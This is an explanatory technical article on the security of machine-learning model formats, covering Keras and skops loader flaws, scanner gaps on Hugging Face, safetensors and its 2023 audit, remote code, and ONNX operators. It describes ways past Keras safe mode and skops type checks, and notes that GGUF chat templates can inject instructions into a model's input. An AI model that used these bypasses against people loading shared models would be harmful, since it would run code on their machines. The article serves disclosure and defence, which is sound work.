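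Two operators in 2,000 are easy to miss, so anyone reviewing a set of this size would have to be very careful. Some users also remained exposed long after a safe version of PyTorch was available, according to the summary of the talk, because the projects they used required a particular version.

Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* describes another problem with the restricted loader. In research from Black Hat Asia 2026, a TorchScript file could trigger a memory error even with `weights_only=True`, as one stage of an attack that ended in code execution. Removing `save` and `from_file` would not prevent such an attack, because it exploits a software bug and doesn't need an I/O operator.

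## Text descriptions that name code: Keras and skops

Keras and skops files can name Python classes and functions, so unlike SavedModel, these formats have no fixed list of operators. Both describe a model in JSON. If the loader looks up each name among all the Python code on the user's computer and calls whatever it finds, someone who writes a JSON file has much the same power as someone who writes a pickle file, even though JSON looks like harmless data.

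### How a Keras file becomes a model

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that holds the weights in one file and a description of the layers in another. The first layer of the iris network, which multiplies, adds and clips at zero, looks roughly like this:

```json
{"module": "keras.layers",
 "class_name": "Dense",
 "config": {"units": 8, "activation": "relu"}}
```

The loader imports the module `keras.layers`, finds `Dense` in it, and builds a layer with eight outputs. Settings can contain other objects, so the loader repeats these steps for each nested object. It then connects the layers. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains that this step can call a layer on values given in the file, so the layer's code may run before the host program receives the model.

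An ONNX runtime also reads names, such as `MatMul`, but looks them up in its own list of operators. Until March 2025, the Keras loader looked up names in any Python module the user had installed.

Keras also had a more obvious weakness in its Lambda layer, which lets a developer use any Python function as a layer. Keras saved the function's compiled code in the model file. *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), by the security company HiddenLayer, showed that this code ran when a user loaded a model in HDF5, Keras's older file format. HiddenLayer also found a file called exploit.h5, uploaded to a malware-scanning site on 25 December 2022. Its Lambda layer only printed "INFECTED", so the file was probably a researcher's test.

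Keras 2.13 added safe mode, which is on by default and blocks Lambda layers that contain code. The documentation for TensorFlow's *load_model* describes no other protection, but it warns that turning safe mode off could allow arbitrary code execution, so a reader might easily conclude that leaving it on prevents this.

### How Keras restricted the names

In a 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues read the latest source code of Keras and skops, concentrating on the security features, including Keras's safe mode. They found six flaws, three in each project, and built a malicious file for each. All six let an attacker run arbitrary code when the file was loaded. The public vulnerability catalogue had previously contained no entries for the `.keras` format or safe mode and only one for skops, probably because few people had looked.

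If a layer's name belonged to an ordinary Python function, Keras accepted the function as a layer without further checks. An attacker could name the function that starts other programs and supply the command as the layer's input. Safe mode didn't prevent this because it looked only for code inside the file. JFrog got the same result with a Lambda layer that named an existing function. Keras always passes such a function a tensor as its first argument, which rules out many dangerous functions. However, JFrog found one in Python's standard library that accepts the tensor and then applies a second function, chosen by the attacker, to a list of items.

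*An allow-list of modules.* Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, accepted names only from Keras itself and three companion libraries.

*Reuse of functions inside the allowed modules.* JFrog published a way around the allow-list eight days later. Keras has a function for downloading files, and a Lambda layer could call it with any web address and destination folder. An attacker could thus overwrite the victim's list of remote-login keys, as with SavedModel. Digregorio and colleagues found a more direct route through another internal function, which changes Keras's global settings. The model could turn safe mode off while Keras was loading it, then make Keras load more of the attacker's code without protection. A model could disable a monitor inside Keras in the same way, which is one reason the monitoring tool that Digregorio and colleagues built in 2026 watches system calls from outside the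 framework.

Keras now also requires any object that a file names from the allowed modules to be of a type designed for saving, such as a layer. The download function fails this test. The developers also put several internal functions on a block-list. According to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), the download attack worked in versions 3.0.0 through 3.10.0, and version 3.11.0 fixed it.

The remaining Keras flaw let the old Lambda attack work through HDF5 files. When a user loaded one with safe mode on, Keras ignored the setting without warning. The documentation said that safe mode applied only to the newer format. But according to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the person who reported the flaw asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect, and none guessed that Keras would ignore the setting. Keras 3.11.3 extended safe mode to HDF5 files.

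These fixes protect only people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after the release of version 3.9.0. That version was the most downloaded, but the second and third most downloaded versions dated from 2023 and had 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

### Built-in layers that open files

The type check brought Keras closer to a fixed set of operators, but some of Keras's own layers do more than turn tensors into tensors. An attacker can use these layers without naming anything the loader should reject.

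`TorchModuleWrapper` lets a Keras model contain part of a PyTorch model, which the wrapper stores in its settings as a pickle. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), published on 17 October, disclosed that loading such a layer could run an attacker's code even with safe mode on. The first affected version was 3.11.0, which also fixed the download attack.

`StringLookup` converts words to numbers using a vocabulary, which the model file can supply as a list or as a path. NVD's *CVE-2025-12058 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that safe mode didn't restrict the path. An attacker could therefore make the loader read a private file into the model's vocabulary, or fetch data from a network address using the victim's machine. To get the private file's contents, the attacker would also need some way to see the model's state or output, as with similar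 attacks on PFA and ONNX. Miggo's *CVE-2025-12058* reports that the patched layer rejects outside vocabulary files in safe mode, so a model must include its vocabulary.

`TFSMLayer` loads a TensorFlow SavedModel from a path in its settings. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), it did so even in safe mode in Keras 3.13.0, and an attacker's code could then run at inference. This one layer on Keras's list therefore gave a model access to all of TensorFlow's I/O operators.

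The weights can also cause trouble, because Keras stores them in HDF5 even inside a `.keras` archive, and HDF5 lets a tensor's data sit in another file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-1669* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this to read local files into the weights, and that safe mode covers rebuilding objects but not reading weights. The first fix missed another HDF5 feature that refers to other files.

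Two flaws from July 2026 arose because Keras treated an unset safe mode as off. Safe mode may be unset when a program rebuilds a single layer from its settings without using Keras's main loading function. One flaw affected Lambda layers (OSV's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026)) and the other affected `TorchModuleWrapper` (INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12484* (2026)).

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and eleven for 2026, not counting withdrawn duplicates. Researchers started looking harder after the first discoveries, and some of the later flaws only crash the program or use up its memory, so the increase doesn't mean Keras is getting worse. But the list gives no sign that researchers are running out of flaws to find.

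### Names that skops checks and names that it uses

A skops file is also a ZIP archive with a JSON description. Each entry, or node, specifies a Python module, a class and the method the loader should use to rebuild the object. skops compares the names with a list of trusted types, which includes scikit-learn's models. If a file contains any other type, skops will not load it until the user approves that type.

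Users may approve more types than they should. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) described a file that would run code if the user approved every unknown type, and noted that both examples in the tutorial would have allowed it. Version 0.10 of skops removed the option to trust everything with one setting, but the documentation still has an example that prints the list of unknown types and then passes the whole list to the loader. The example is harmless because it loads a model that the user has just saved, but the same page later warns against approving types this way.

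The three flaws that Digregorio and colleagues found were worse, because even a careful user could miss them:

- One kind of node fetches part of an existing object, such as one of its methods. skops checked the class and module named in the node, but a different field determined which part it fetched. By chaining such nodes, an attacker could get from a trusted scikit-learn model to Python's built-in functions, including those that run source code. The user would see only a harmless type, such as a whole number.
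- Another kind of node calls a function from Python's `operator` module. skops checked the full name in the file but ignored the module part when it loaded the function. A name that seemed to belong to scikit-learn could therefore call an `operator` function that runs any other function.
- skops can also generate a documentation page for a model, which involves loading it. If the file wasn't a ZIP archive, skops silently switched to a pickle-based loader, even if the file's name ended in `.skops`.

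In the first two cases, the check and the loader interpreted the same text differently, which is one of the two patterns that Momot, Bratus and colleagues identified in input-handling bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54413* (2025) describes the method flaw as the more severe because it depends less on which types the user trusts. Version 0.12 fixed both by checking the fields the loader actually uses, and version 0.13 made the pickle-based loader require explicit permission.

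The same kind of mistake later turned up elsewhere. According to the skops changelog, a file containing a random-number generator could make the loader call a function named in the file, even though skops had reported nothing untrusted. Version 0.15 fixed this and removed two scikit-learn decision-tree types from the trusted list. skops had checked that an object was a tree but not that the positions stored in it were valid, so a malicious tree could make scikit-learn read outside its memory and crash.

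### What the scanners on Hugging Face found

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six malicious files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Each file opened a command line on the computer that loaded it. The researchers did not try to disguise the files, and they added some harmless and malicious Keras models for comparison. Hugging Face shows the most severe result from its scanners as the final label.

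| File | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras: function named as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras: safe mode turned off by the model | Suspicious | Never finished | None |
| Keras: malicious Lambda layer in HDF5 | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| skops: hidden access to part of an object | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| skops: misleading function name | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
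| skops: pickle with a `.skops` name | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras: harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The two malicious skops files were labeled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format, although Hugging Face introduced it in 2022 as a secure way to share models. PickleScan also relied on file names. It reported the malicious pickle as "not a pickle" when its name ended in `.skops`, but flagged the same file when the name ended in `.pkl`.

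The test used too few files to show how often the scanners are wrong, and the companies may have improved them since. It does show that a file could be labeled "Safe" when no scanner had been able to interpret it.

### What users expect from safe mode

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning. Of the 62 who completed the survey, the results cover only the 53 who had experience of sharing or loading models. Respondents looked at short pieces of code that load a shared model and rated how comfortable they would be running each one, from 1 to 10. The researchers didn't tell them that the survey was about security.

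Turning safe mode on raised the average rating from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number of people worried about arbitrary code execution from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised the average less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the name "safe mode" may be part of the reason, but people also read in the PyTorch question that they would have to get the model's code separately, which could have worried them. Of the 53 people, 39 said that using a hub with a built-in scanner would make them more comfortable.

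The researchers recruited people through social media and direct contacts, and they describe the results as indicative rather than representative. The difference for safe mode is far too large to be chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹), but that doesn't make the sample typical. The two Keras examples were identical except for the setting, which may have drawn attention to it. Some increase in comfort is reasonable, since safe mode blocks the simplest attack. It is more worrying that only eight people still saw a risk of code execution, half of them security specialists.

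### Can a loader in Python be safe?

Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, marked the HDF5 flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. It said that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", because loading an untrusted model is like running untrusted code. It added that the Keras team might disagree, and the Keras team did fix the flaw.

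Both decisions are defensible. A patch can make attacks harder even if nobody promises to stop them all. But the setting's name suggests such a promise, and most users will never see the private correspondence in which it was withdrawn.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's expressiveness matters more than whether it stores data or code. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, supports their point. It also saves models as JSON, but its files describe only a fixed kind of model whose code is already in the library, so they contain no executable code and don't need to name any.

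"Expressiveness" needs a qualification, though, because the danger comes from what a file can access rather than what it can compute. The attack on `StringLookup` needed only one layer with a file path.

Google's claim is therefore right about loaders that turn names from a file into arbitrary Python objects, but too broad if it means any loader written in Python. A loader could map `Dense` and a few other names to its own functions in a short table, and refuse every other name. JFrog suggested a partial step in this direction, a setting that lets users list the functions a Lambda layer may call.

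The designers of such a table would still have to review every entry, as the later Keras flaws show. They could include `StringLookup` if its vocabulary had to be in the model file, but they would have to leave out `TFSMLayer` and `TorchModuleWrapper` because each loads a model in a less restricted format.

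## Files that hold weights and no graph: safetensors and its relatives

Keras and skops files are risky because they name the code that rebuilds the model, which a file containing only weights doesn't need to do. Hugging Face designed safetensors, a weights-only format, to replace pickle, and it is now the default way to share models on the hub. But the recipient still has to get the model's formula from somewhere else. This can be about as safe as a fixed set of operators if the formula comes from a library the recipient already trusts, but the safe weight file offers no protection if the formula comes from a stranger as Python code.

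### A safetensors file, byte by byte

The graph y = relu(Wx + b) from the earlier example has two tensors to save. W has the rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), and b is (1, −4). According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file has three parts: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the tensor data. If each number takes four bytes, the header is:

```json
{"W":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]},"b":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[16,24]}}
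```

This text is 112 bytes long, and the whole file is 144:

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 112, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Header length |
| 8–119 | The text above | Header |
| 120–135 | 0, 0, 128, 63, 0, 0, 0, 192, 0, 0, 64, 64, 0, 0, 128, 63 | W: 1, −2, 3, 1 |
| 136–143 | 0, 0, 128, 63, 0, 0, 128, 192 | b: 1, −4 |

The offsets are relative to the start of the tensor data, so b begins at byte 120 + 16 = 136. The second offset marks the first byte after the tensor. The program that writes the file pads the header with spaces to a multiple of 8 bytes, but this header is already 112 bytes long and needs no padding.

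The header can also have a `__metadata__` entry, which holds labelled text, such as the name of the framework that saved the file. The format has no field for an operator, a Python function or the path of another file. A host program could still cause a problem by treating metadata as a path and opening it, but the format gives it no reason to.

### What a reader has to check

The standard reader is written in Rust, a memory-safe language. Its core, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, accepts a file only if:

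1. The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes and fits inside the file.
2. The header is valid JSON and gives each tensor a shape, two offsets and one of 20 known number types.
3. The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ends.
4. Each tensor's length matches its shape and number type. W has 2 × 2 numbers of 4 bytes each, which makes 16 bytes.
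5. The sizes aren't so large that the calculation in check 4 overflows.
6. The last tensor ends where the file ends. Here, 8 + 112 + 24 = 144.

The third check also protects the computer's memory by rejecting any overlap between tensors. Without it, an attacker could make a small file expand until it filled the memory by having many tensors use the same bytes. One of Hugging Face's test files does this on a small scale, with ten tensors that all use the same 16 bytes.

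The safetensors reader doesn't check the numbers themselves, which can include infinity or "not a number". The specification also requires a header to begin with an opening brace, but the developers have left the code for this check switched off, so the reader accepts a header that begins with a space, which a stricter reader would reject.

Hugging Face compares the safetensors library's roughly 400 lines of code with 210,000 for HDF5, the format Keras uses for weights. The 400-line figure is out of date, since `tensor.rs` alone now has almost 900 lines excluding tests, but one person can still read the whole library.

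### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and Stability AI, a company known for image models, commissioned an outside review of the safetensors library. The security company Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks on it from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports ten findings: three of medium severity, three of low severity, three informational and one unrated.

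The first finding was that an attacker could make a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats. The safetensors reader didn't yet check that the last tensor ended where the file ended, so an attacker could append any data. Programs that open ZIP archives accept other data in front of the archive, and a `.keras` file is a ZIP archive. So one program could load a harmless safetensors model from a file while another loaded a malicious Keras model from it. The reviewers built polyglots with four other formats and included them in their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive.

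Hugging Face added the missing check, but polyglots are still possible. The specification now states that the ban on gaps prevents them, but the reader accepts any bytes as tensor values, so an attacker could declare the ZIP archive as the last tensor and the file would still be valid in both formats. The ban does force the attacker to list the extra data in the header, where a host with a list of expected tensors can detect it. Safetensors still lacks the fixed signature and version number that Trail of Bits also recommended putting at the start of every file to make it harder to confuse with other formats.

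Another finding was an integer overflow in the size check. A tensor with 2⁶² + 4 numbers of four bytes each needs 2⁶⁴ + 16 bytes, but a 64-bit calculation drops the 2⁶⁴ and gives 16. A file could thus declare this tensor, supply only 16 bytes and pass the check. In a language without memory safety, a program that used the tensor might read other data from memory. Rust stops the program instead, so the attacker could only cause a crash. The reader now detects the overflow.

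The reviewers also found that different programs could read the same file differently. Hugging Face's *Safetensors*, an early description of the format, didn't specify what to do if a header lists the same tensor name twice. According to Dahlgren and colleagues, the standard reader rejected such files, Python's JSON parser kept the second entry, and a popular Go parser kept the first. Someone could therefore test one set of weights and deploy another. The specification now forbids duplicate names but warns that some parsers may not enforce this. Trail of Bits suggested replacing JSON with a simple binary header, from which a tool could generate matching readers in any language, but Hugging Face kept JSON.

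Two findings involved arbitrary code execution, and neither was in the reader itself. First, installing the Python package could bring in outdated libraries, including versions of PaddlePaddle, another machine-learning framework, with a critical flaw of this kind. Second, a script that converts PyTorch files to safetensors opened them with the unrestricted pickle loader. The developers responded by adding a warning and a confirmation step to the script. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the review found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. That is fair as a description of the format, but anyone who converts a stranger's pickle file has to open it first, which risks running malicious code.

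When Trail of Bits checked the fixes in April 2023, it counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The exception was a recommendation to ban empty tensors. Hugging Face banned them, then reversed the change because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. Two person-weeks is a reasonable amount of time to review a library this small, though it would be very little for a large framework.

### Who maintains the format now

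Safetensors has joined the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. PyTorch's *Safetensors* dates the transfer to March 2026, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced it on 8 April. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the repository, but two Hugging Face employees still lead the project day to day. The file format didn't change. The maintainers are also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch itself may save models in this format, which would remove one of the main reasons people still create pickle files.

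Safetensors succeeded partly because of its safety, but also because a program can read one tensor without loading the rest of the file, which helps when several processors share a large model. Hugging Face reports that this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

### Restricting pickle instead

PyTorch's weights-only setting is meant to achieve a similar result while keeping pickle, by giving the loader an allow-list. Digregorio and colleagues explain that this limits the file to tensors and simple types such as numbers and text. Hugging Face had rejected restricted pickle loaders in its advice on scanning because someone had already published a way around one.

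CVE-2025-32434, a different weakness, let TorchScript files run code despite this setting. OSV rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. The attack reportedly went around the allow-list rather than defeating it. The PyTorch version that fixed the flaw was also the first to turn the setting on by default, so most of the people exposed had turned it on themselves, probably to be safe.

To restrict a powerful format, developers have to find every route from the file to a dangerous function, including routes that other teams added for other reasons. The safetensors reader never had a dangerous function. The bugs found in its 2023 review caused crashes or led different programs to read the same file differently. The restricted loader is still worth having because it works with existing pickle files, but safetensors is the better choice for new files.

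### Where the computation went

The 144-byte file above contains W and b but doesn't include the instructions to multiply by W, add b and clip at zero. Most users of safetensors get these steps from a library. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, contains Python code for many architectures, where an architecture is a model's formula without the learned numbers. Each model comes with a settings file that names its architecture and gives details such as the number of layers. Transformers looks up the name in its own table and builds the model from its own code. The table resembles a fixed set of operators, except that each entry is an entire model instead of a step like MatMul.

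If Transformers doesn't include a model's architecture, the model's author can supply Python files alongside the weights. The library downloads and runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The code then has all the user's permissions, like code from a malicious pickle. The fake models that JFrog found in November 2026 relied on this option.

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem" to the architecture code. This is true when the code comes from the model's author. When it comes from Transformers, the user has to trust one library for thousands of models, which is an improvement. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) overstates the benefit when it presents the project's move to the foundation as reducing risks from "model architectures and execution", because safetensors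 files contain no architecture and the format can't make one safe.

Trusting an author's code once can also mean trusting later versions of it. If someone takes over the author's account and changes the Python files, a user who downloads the model again may run the new code without noticing. Users can prevent this by specifying the exact revision they have reviewed.

### How many models come with their own code

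*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. The share was 3.2% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other hubs. All 42 repositories in two small collections, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, depended on custom code.

These figures only roughly indicate how many models need the option. The researchers looked for a tag or for certain file names, such as those beginning with "modeling_", so some of the models they counted may load without the extra code. On the other hand, counting repositories treats a famous model the same as one that nobody downloads. Their main example of a model with its own Python files is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

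The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from fewer than 100 a month in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025, then fell to 1,258 in August. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peaks to major releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, which thousands of people then adapted. The timing fits, but they don't test this explanation.

Of the 128,487 Python files in the study, 67,009 could run while a model was loading. Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns, flagged 4.6% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. About two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved unsafe loading of saved objects, often with pickle. A model can therefore have its weights in safetensors and still come with code that opens pickle files.

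The study gives little evidence about how much of this code is malicious. A search for known malware patterns matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 83% of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. PickleScan, ModelScan and two other scanners found nothing in the code that runs during loading, but they mainly inspect saved model files and aren't designed to review Python programs.

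None of the five platforms fully isolated custom code in a sandbox as of October 2025. Hugging Face scans uploads and shows warnings, and OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution. Users have to understand the option to make a sensible choice, and many don't. In over 600 online discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found people who thought the option only allowed the library to load a model's metadata. Others understood the risk and copied the code into their own projects, or asked the library's developers to add the architecture so they wouldn't need the option.

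### XGBoost, where the formula never changes

Every standard XGBoost model is a list of decision trees, so the library needs only one procedure for all of them. Each branch in a tree contains the index of an input, a threshold and the positions of the two possible next nodes. In a model for iris flowers, a branch might send petals shorter than 2.5 cm one way and longer petals the other. Each leaf contains a number. To make a prediction, XGBoost follows every tree to a leaf and adds up the numbers.

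A JSON file with these values is therefore a complete model for making predictions. Using it doesn't require Python code from the author or a choice among hundreds of architectures. As Digregorio and colleagues point out, XGBoost's developers don't advertise this as a security feature. It follows from XGBoost having only one kind of model. A program reading the file doesn't have to decide which code to trust, though it still has to check that the positions in a tree are valid, since skops had such a flaw.

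XGBoost's JSON file leaves out some settings for further training, such as maximum tree depth. For distributed training, where several computers work on one model, XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle, which preserves these settings, but loading a pickle file can run arbitrary code. A user who receives a model from a stranger can avoid this risk by asking for the JSON file and entering the settings by hand.

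### GGUF and the chat template

A GGUF file contains the weights, the name of an architecture such as "llama", its settings and usually a chat template, which is a small program supplied by the file's author. The main runtime for these files, llama.cpp, has compiled code for each architecture it supports and rejects names it doesn't recognise. Apart from memory errors in the software that reads the file, this way of choosing an architecture is as restrictive as Transformers without the remote-code option.

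The chat template is written in Jinja, a language that developers mostly use to generate web pages. A typical template loops through the messages in a conversation, labels each one as the user's or the model's, and joins them into one text. This requires only simple text operations, but the usual Jinja interpreter runs in Python and lets a template look up the attributes of Python objects. Without further restrictions, a template can use these attributes to reach a function that runs commands, as the malicious skops files did.

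Until 2024, llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, processed the templates in GGUF files with an unrestricted Jinja interpreter, so a malicious model could run any program on the user's computer. The flaw is known as CVE-2024-34359. The developers fixed it by switching to Jinja's own restricted interpreter, which blocks access to Python's internals. Transformers uses the same kind of interpreter for the templates that accompany safetensors models.

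This interpreter, which Jinja's developers call a sandbox, restricts a powerful language, as PyTorch's restricted pickle loader does, without any enforcement by the operating system. The developers have since had to fix several ways to escape it. llama.cpp instead interprets templates with its own C++ code, which has no Python objects for a template to reach. Neither approach limits the text that a template can produce, so an attacker can still use a template to insert instructions into the model's input, as in the GGUF campaign that Düzgün found.

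## What a fixed set of operators cannot express, and the ways to extend it

A weights-only file leaves the model's formula to a library. A graph file includes the formula, so its author has to write it with the operators that the format's designers chose. People may call such a format inflexible because its operators can't express a model at all, because they express it in a form that runs too slowly, or because the author has to wait for a new version of the standard. Only the first problem forces a choice between safety and usefulness. Developers can often fix the other two without giving the model access to files or networks.

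### What a graph without I/O can't do

ONNX has loops, branches and integer arithmetic, which are enough in principle for any computation that turns tensors into tensors. The only models its standard operators can't express at all are those that depend on something besides their inputs, such as a live database. WebNN has no loops, so it also can't express a calculation whose number of steps depends on the data.

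| Task | Can a graph without I/O do it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New activation function | Yes | Some speed, unless the runtime merges the steps |
| New attention variant | Yes | Often a lot of speed and memory |
| Text-generation loop | Yes in ONNX, no in WebNN | The host may have to run the loop |
| Tokenizer | Yes in ONNX | Slow and awkward to write |
| Image decoder | Yes | Impractical without a special operator |
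| Retrieval from a live database | No | The host has to do the search |
| Continued training | Yes | The author has to include the gradients |

A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each new token to compute the next. The number of steps in an answer isn't known until the model produces an end marker. An ONNX file can contain this loop, but a web page that uses WebNN has to run it in JavaScript and call the graph once per token. This adds little overhead, and the host can stop the loop at any time.

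The intermediate results for earlier tokens are a bigger problem, because the graph returns them and the host passes them back in. If they take up 1 GB after 10,000 tokens, a graph that returns a new copy writes 1 GB to add about 100 KB. The release notes for version 1.19.0 (ONNX, 2025) list a new operator, `TensorScatter`, and a change to the attention operator that let a runtime update the old copy in place. Updating in place is compatible with a ban on side effects as long as nothing else uses the old copy.

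A tokenizer turns text into token numbers. According to ONNX's *Releases*, version 1.15.0 added operators that split text, join it and match it against a pattern. These may be enough for a tokenizer that looks up whole words. Large language models often use a tokenizer that starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that ranks highest in a learned list. A graph could do this with integers and a loop, but developers normally leave it to a library. The stranger who supplies the model then provides only data, namely the vocabulary and the list of pairs, and the procedure comes from software the user already trusts.

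ONNX 1.15.0 also added `ImageDecoder`, which takes the bytes of an image file as a tensor and returns the pixels, so it needs no file name and does no I/O. But image decoders are long and complicated, and an attacker could try to exploit a bug in one by storing a malformed image among a model's weights and having the model pass it to the operator. The attacker wouldn't need control over the user's own pictures. A host that already has an up-to-date decoder is better off using that and passing the pixels to the model.

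Retrieval is the only task in the table that needs I/O, though a fixed collection can be stored in the weights. A million documents, each represented by 768 four-byte numbers, take up about 3 GB. The graph can compare a query with all of them in one matrix multiplication and pick the closest. For a live database, the developer can split the model in two. The first graph returns a query, the host chooses a database and searches it, and the second graph receives the results. The model never gets the database's address or password. This split doesn't work for a model that has to choose its own sources, but few people would want an untrusted file to do that.

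Training doesn't need I/O either, but it does need gradients, which measure how the result changes with each weight. JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, leaves them out of an exported function by default. JAX's *Exporting and serializing staged-out computations* gives the example of f(x) = 7x³ exported with three levels of derivatives, where the recipient can compute the first three derivatives but gets an error on the fourth. Training is out of scope for jax2onnx, a converter from JAX to ONNX. A user may therefore be unable to retrain a downloaded model, but only because the exporter left out the gradients.

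### Building GELU from five operators

An activation function is a curve that a network applies to every number in a tensor. The clipping at zero in the iris network is the simplest common one. Many language models use a smoother curve called GELU, which ONNX's *Gelu* defines as

y = 0.5 · x · (1 + erf(x / √2))

where erf is an S-shaped function from statistics that rises from −1 to 1. ONNX has had a `Gelu` operator since version 20 of its main operator set. An author who used an earlier version had to write five nodes:

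| Node | Tensors read | Tensors written | Value if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = Div(x, √2) | x | a | 0.707 |
| b = Erf(a) | a | b | 0.683 |
| c = Add(b, 1) | b | c | 1.683 |
| d = Mul(x, c) | x, c | d | 1.683 |
| y = Mul(d, 0.5) | d | y | 0.841 |

If the runtime executes the five nodes one at a time, it reads a full tensor six times and writes one five times. A single GELU operator reads x once and writes y once, so the five nodes need nine extra passes through memory. For a 1,000 by 4,096 tensor of four-byte numbers, the runtime moves 180 MB instead of 33 MB.

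Memory speed usually limits simple arithmetic like this, so the step could take up to 5.5 times as long. If GELU took 2% of the running time as one operator, it would take up to 11% of the old total, making the whole model up to 9% slower. These figures come from counting memory traffic, and the slowdown may be smaller on a real processor, which can keep some of the data in its cache.

A compiler can avoid the extra passes by fusing the nodes. The fused code reads each number once, carries out all five steps and writes only the result. This works because every step treats each number separately and the intermediate tensors have the same shape. The compiler also has to confirm that nothing else uses a, b, c or d. If the host had requested b as an extra output, for example, the fused code would have to write b as well.

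The ban on side effects helps compilers optimize a model. *Side Effects & Speculation*, part of the documentation for MLIR, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, explains that a compiler can reorder or remove operations that only consume and produce values. If operations have hidden effects, the compiler must analyze them further first.

Other tools fuse only known patterns. OpenVINO's *Gelu-2* describes how OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models, recognises a combination of operators equivalent to GELU and replaces it with a single operator. But such a tool can miss a formula written in a slightly different order, and it has no pattern for a new function. Some tools also save the fused node as Microsoft's own `Gelu`, which adds a non-standard operator set to the file. A host that accepts only standard sets would reject the file, so it makes more sense to fuse the nodes after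 checking it.

Composition can also fail outright. When ONNX added GELU, it defined the operator as a function with two possible bodies, one for the exact formula and one for this approximation:

y = 0.5 · x · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715 · x³)))

The approximation takes eight operators and 18 passes through memory when written out. ONNX Runtime's *Add BF16 CUDA version for Gelu-20 ONNX op* describes a version of Google's Gemma-3 1B language model that used bfloat16, a compact number type, and wouldn't load. ONNX Runtime had no `Gelu` for this type on NVIDIA processors, so it broke the operator down into primitives. One of these was `Pow`, presumably for the x³, and ONNX Runtime had no suitable version of that either. The model loaded only after the developers added a native `Gelu`. A model that is valid under the standard may therefore still not run if the runtime lacks a primitive for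 the required number type and processor.

### Why attention is harder to fuse

Attention is the part of a language model that compares every token with every other. For 10,000 tokens this gives a table of 100 million scores, or 200 MB at two bytes per score. An author can build attention from matrix multiplication and softmax, which turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to one. A runtime that executes these operators separately writes the table, reads it for softmax, writes the proportions and reads them again. This moves 800 MB, and a large model does it many times per answer.

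A hand-written kernel (a small program for a graphics processor) can work through the table in blocks that fit in the processor's fast memory, without ever storing the whole table. A compiler that only merges neighbouring steps can't produce this method, because softmax divides each entry by its row's total, which the processor can't compute until it has read the whole row. The hand-written kernel keeps a running total and corrects earlier results as it processes new blocks. If a new attention variant needs a new trick of this kind, a graph of primitives will probably stay slow until someone adds an operator or builds the trick into a compiler.

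PyTorch's FlexAttention is a promising compromise. A model's author writes a small function that changes the attention scores, and PyTorch generates a fast kernel that includes it. ONNX added an operator with the same name to its preview set in version 1.22.0. If ONNX represents the function as a graph of ordinary operators, the function would have no side effects, for the same reason that the body of a loop has none. Authors could then try many variants of attention at close to full speed without including custom code in the model.

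### How long authors wait for new operators

ONNX added attention as a standard operator in version 1.18.0, released in May 2025 (ONNX, 2025), about eight years after researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models. For most of that time, model authors could build attention from simpler operators but had no fast standard version. In August 2025, ONNX also added Swish, an activation function that needs only a sigmoid and a multiplication.

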